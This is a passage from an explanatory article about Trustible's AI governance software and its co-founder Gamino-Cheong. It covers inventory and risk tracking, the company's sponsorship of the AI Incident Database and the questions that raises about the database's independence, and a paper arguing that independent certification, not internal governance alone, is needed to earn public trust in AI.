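In a comment on Qwoted, Gamino-Cheong said that AI should never decide whether to dismiss or discipline an employee. His position is stricter than the EU AI Act, which treats certain systems used for these decisions as high-risk but does not ban them.

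Finally, the insurer keeps its answers, test results and approvals as evidence that it can export for an auditor. After launch, it can track a measure such as the share of women shortlisted and receive an alert when that share crosses a threshold. Trustible controls approvals and records but does not run the CV program, so it cannot block the program's launch if reviewers reject it, or stop a bad ranking from reaching a recruiter.

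There is little independent evidence of how well Trustible's software works. Gartner has five customer reviews, all five-star and dated 6 to 10 April 2026, so Trustible may have asked for them at about the same time. Several praise the support staff as well as the software. One reviewer wanted easier navigation, and another said the many options took time to learn. None of the reviewers said whether the software had prevented any harm.

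### What carries over from legislative tracking

The work has the same broad steps as the legislative tracking that Gamino-Cheong knew from FiscalNote.

| Step | Legislative tracking | AI governance software |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | A crawler copies bills from legislatures' websites | Employees describe their AI systems, and vendors supply documents |
| Structure | Software translates each state's terms into common ones | Software sorts the answers into uses, models, vendors and risks |
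| Match | A saved search finds the bills that concern a client | Rules find the laws, standards and risks that concern each use |
| Alert | The client hears about a new bill | The client hears about a new AI incident or vendor disclosure |

Skills in structuring and matching carry over best. In April 2024, Trustible published ratings of what the developers of 21 leading language models had disclosed about them, according to its *Special Edition*. This work resembles FiscalNote's because it turns public documents from many sources into records that a client can compare. Kierce said the goal was to turn technical documentation into "actionable business and risk insights", according to TMCnet (2024). The ratings measure openness rather than safety, so a developer could in principle score well by thoroughly documenting a dangerous model.

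The two kinds of work differ most in how they collect information. A bill is an official public text, and a crawler that misses it today can find it tomorrow. Governance software depends on what customers disclose about their own systems. If a manager at the insurer buys the CV program and never fills in the form, the program will be missing from the inventory and from every later step.

Automation might fill some of these gaps. Carahsoft's *How Trustible Helps Agencies Get AI Governance Done, Starting Day One*, a reseller's page for public agencies, says the inventory automatically takes in metadata and tracks usage. OECD's *Trustible AI Governance Platform*, a catalogue entry, mentions direct links to the tools developers use to run models. The CTO Club lists only Jira, Microsoft Forms and a few sign-on services, and considers the limited integrations a weakness. Even good integrations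 would help only with systems that someone had connected.

Companies may also have a reason to leave things out. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), Sean McGregor argues that they avoid recording AI harms because opposing lawyers could obtain the records in a lawsuit. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. He had hoped that companies would contribute to a shared record, but few had done so after eight years.

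The insurer would face this problem if it found that the CV program ranked older applicants lower. A written record would help it fix the fault, but if it did nothing, the same record could help a rejected applicant sue. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. A bill tracker doesn't have this problem, because a client loses nothing when the tracker finds a bill.

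Gamino-Cheong's experience with predictive models is also less useful here. FiscalNote could test a forecast against what happened to the bill, but a risk score is much harder to check. A lack of complaints about the CV program may mean that it is fair, or that the people it wrongly rejected never found out. This may be one reason Trustible relies on rules and expert-written lists of risks, as The CTO Club describes, rather than a model trained on past outcomes.

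### What healthcare customers ask for

In the March 2026 interview with CHAI, Gamino-Cheong described himself as a machine learning engineer "working at the intersection of AI and policy". Kierce said that healthcare organisations ask him for best practices in adopting AI and for help thinking about its particular risks.

Part of their difficulty is volume. Kierce said a hospital system might have hundreds or even thousands of AI uses and only a handful of people to review them. Small differences between uses can also change the risk a great deal. For example, recording a patient talking to a doctor carries very different risks from recording an internal call, even if the same software does both.

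Gamino-Cheong was more concerned with what happens after approval. He said many organisations have a process for reviewing proposed uses, but a model they deployed a year earlier may not suit newer agentic systems, which carry out tasks with less human direction, so they may have to reassess or replace it. Developers often reveal little about what changed between versions of a model, so customers have to make their own assessments. He also said staff need training to recognise hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, and to distinguish between types of them.

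Some of these questions have no settled answer for the software to supply. Kierce's example was how much hallucination is acceptable in a medical setting, where the science of measuring risk is still developing. A hospital can record a limit in Trustible and receive an alert when a system exceeds it, but someone still has to choose the limit. Kierce added that hospitals should also weigh the benefits, since AI may sometimes be less risky than the human alternative.

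### The AI Incident Database

Gamino-Cheong told CHAI that Trustible updates its risk assessments partly by analysing AI incidents, so that customers learn about risks they had not thought of. In January 2026 the company led the first group of sponsors of McGregor's AI Incident Database, which holds more than 5,000 reports.

Under the agreement, Trustible compares new incidents with the uses, models and vendors in each customer's inventory and sends an alert when one matches. If a newspaper reported that the insurer's CV program had rejected qualified women elsewhere, and the database added the case, the insurer would get an alert. These alerts are the part of Trustible's product most like FiscalNote's bill alerts. They can cover only harms that become public, and McGregor's account of corporate silence suggests that many do not.

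McGregor (2026), in *Funding the AIID*, wrote that the database's hosting costs had jumped in December, after users transferred enough data in one month to download the whole collection nearly 80,000 times. He did not think philanthropy was well suited to routine upkeep and hoped that companies selling governance and compliance services would pay for it. The sponsorship began as a one-year trial.

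In the sponsorship announcement, Gamino-Cheong said Trustible was "committed to supporting RAIC's independence, not shaping it", referring to the Responsible AI Collaborative, the nonprofit that runs the database. He said editorial control had given the nonprofit its credibility and should stay in-house. Trustible also promised to have no say in which incidents the database includes or how its editors evaluate them.

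McGregor's post, however, offers sponsors "direct input into the development of the database". The two statements are compatible if the input concerns matters such as search functions or data feeds. They are less clearly compatible if it concerns categories. Trustible's alerts work better when incidents have precise labels for models and vendors, and editors who spend time on those labels have less time for other work.

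The database's independence would be harder to maintain if it included a report of harm by one of Trustible's customers. There is no sign that Trustible has interfered, but the nonprofit now has a financial reason to keep its sponsors happy. Outsiders can check the nonprofit's decisions against its published methodology, which is better protection than a sponsor's promise not to interfere.

### Standards, Georgetown and the newsletter

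According to the McCourt School of Public Policy, Gamino-Cheong also contributes to standards work at IEEE, an engineering association, and in the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group linked to the US standards agency. The school does not describe his contributions. The work is relevant to his job because Trustible's software matches customers' records to such standards, and a company that helps write them learns about changes early.

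Gamino-Cheong's two-year affiliation with Georgetown's Massive Data Institute should have ended by now, unless Georgetown extended it. BBB National Programs still listed it in 2025, and Georgetown does not appear to have announced that it ended or was renewed. The only other person in the first group of affiliates was Eleni Antoniadou Dimokidis, who led healthcare technology for Amazon Web Services in Asia and the Pacific.

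Trustible's newsletter, which began in January 2024, is closer to Gamino-Cheong's old field. The first issue covered a decision by US regulators to let Apple and Disney shareholders vote on the companies' use of AI, and a NIST report on attacks against AI systems. Trustible added short notes on why the news mattered to legal and risk staff, a format similar to FiscalNote's.

Reletter's directory lists Gamino-Cheong, Tanner Bokor and John Hopkins-Gillispie as writers of *The Trustible AI Newsletter*. But the first issue is signed "The Trustible Team", and the archive credits later ones to the company, so the newsletter's opinions are not necessarily his. In an April 2025 issue, for example, Trustible argued under its own name for version numbers that show how much an AI model has changed. That position fits his complaint to CHAI about unexplained changes between versions.

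### Can internal governance earn public trust?

Trustible promises to help organisations build trust in AI. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, which the Digital Trust Council published in July 2026, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues argue that internal governance cannot build that trust alone, however well a company carries it out. They do not single out Trustible, but their argument applies directly to the kind of work its software supports.

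The argument starts with the point that careful and careless companies can make the same claims about responsible AI. Buyers who cannot tell them apart discount both, so the careful company pays for its checks without earning more for them. Publishing its systems' weaknesses would help competitors and people who want to sue, and readers would still have only the company's word. Companies can also drop internal governance without outsiders noticing much. Papakonstantinou and colleagues point out that Meta disbanded its responsible AI team and Microsoft closed its ethics and society division.

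They also object that most governance relies on records, which can show that a company followed a process but not that the people affected were better off. In the hiring example, the insurer could have a complete file on its CV program even if the program passed over good applicants. Papakonstantinou and colleagues compared ten governance instruments and found that none required evidence of benefit. They propose that independent bodies certify systems by examining them in use and giving them grades that buyers could compare.

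Neither Gamino-Cheong nor Trustible appears to have responded to the paper, but they would probably accept parts of it. Kierce told CHAI that risk often depends more on the use than on the model, and that organisations should think about benefits as much as risks. Trustible has also sought outside checks. It joined the RAI Institute, which Papakonstantinou and colleagues count among the few initiatives close to what they want. It has held a webinar on standards and assurance with Databricks and the audit firm Schellman, and its partner Armilla AI both assesses and insures AI models.

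None of these is the certification the paper proposes. ISO 42001, for instance, covers how an organisation manages AI, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues gave it their lowest mark for evidence of impact. Trustible could still benefit if such certification spread, because certifiers would need risk records, test results and incident logs, and the paper proposes building on records companies already keep.

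According to The CTO Club, Trustible has passed a SOC 2 audit, an independent check of how a business protects customer data. This supports the case for outside audits, since Trustible evidently saw value in having an outsider confirm its security. Papakonstantinou and colleagues use SOC 2 as a model because it spread without a legal requirement, after large buyers began to demand it from their suppliers.

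The case for AI certification is weaker on effectiveness. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which 59% of the US public had little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly. The survey shows a lack of trust, but not that a certificate would restore it. Their evidence for that comes from fields such as green building and data security, where inspectors measure things that are better defined than the benefit of a hiring tool. They also concede that many buyers may keep choosing on price, convenience or brand.
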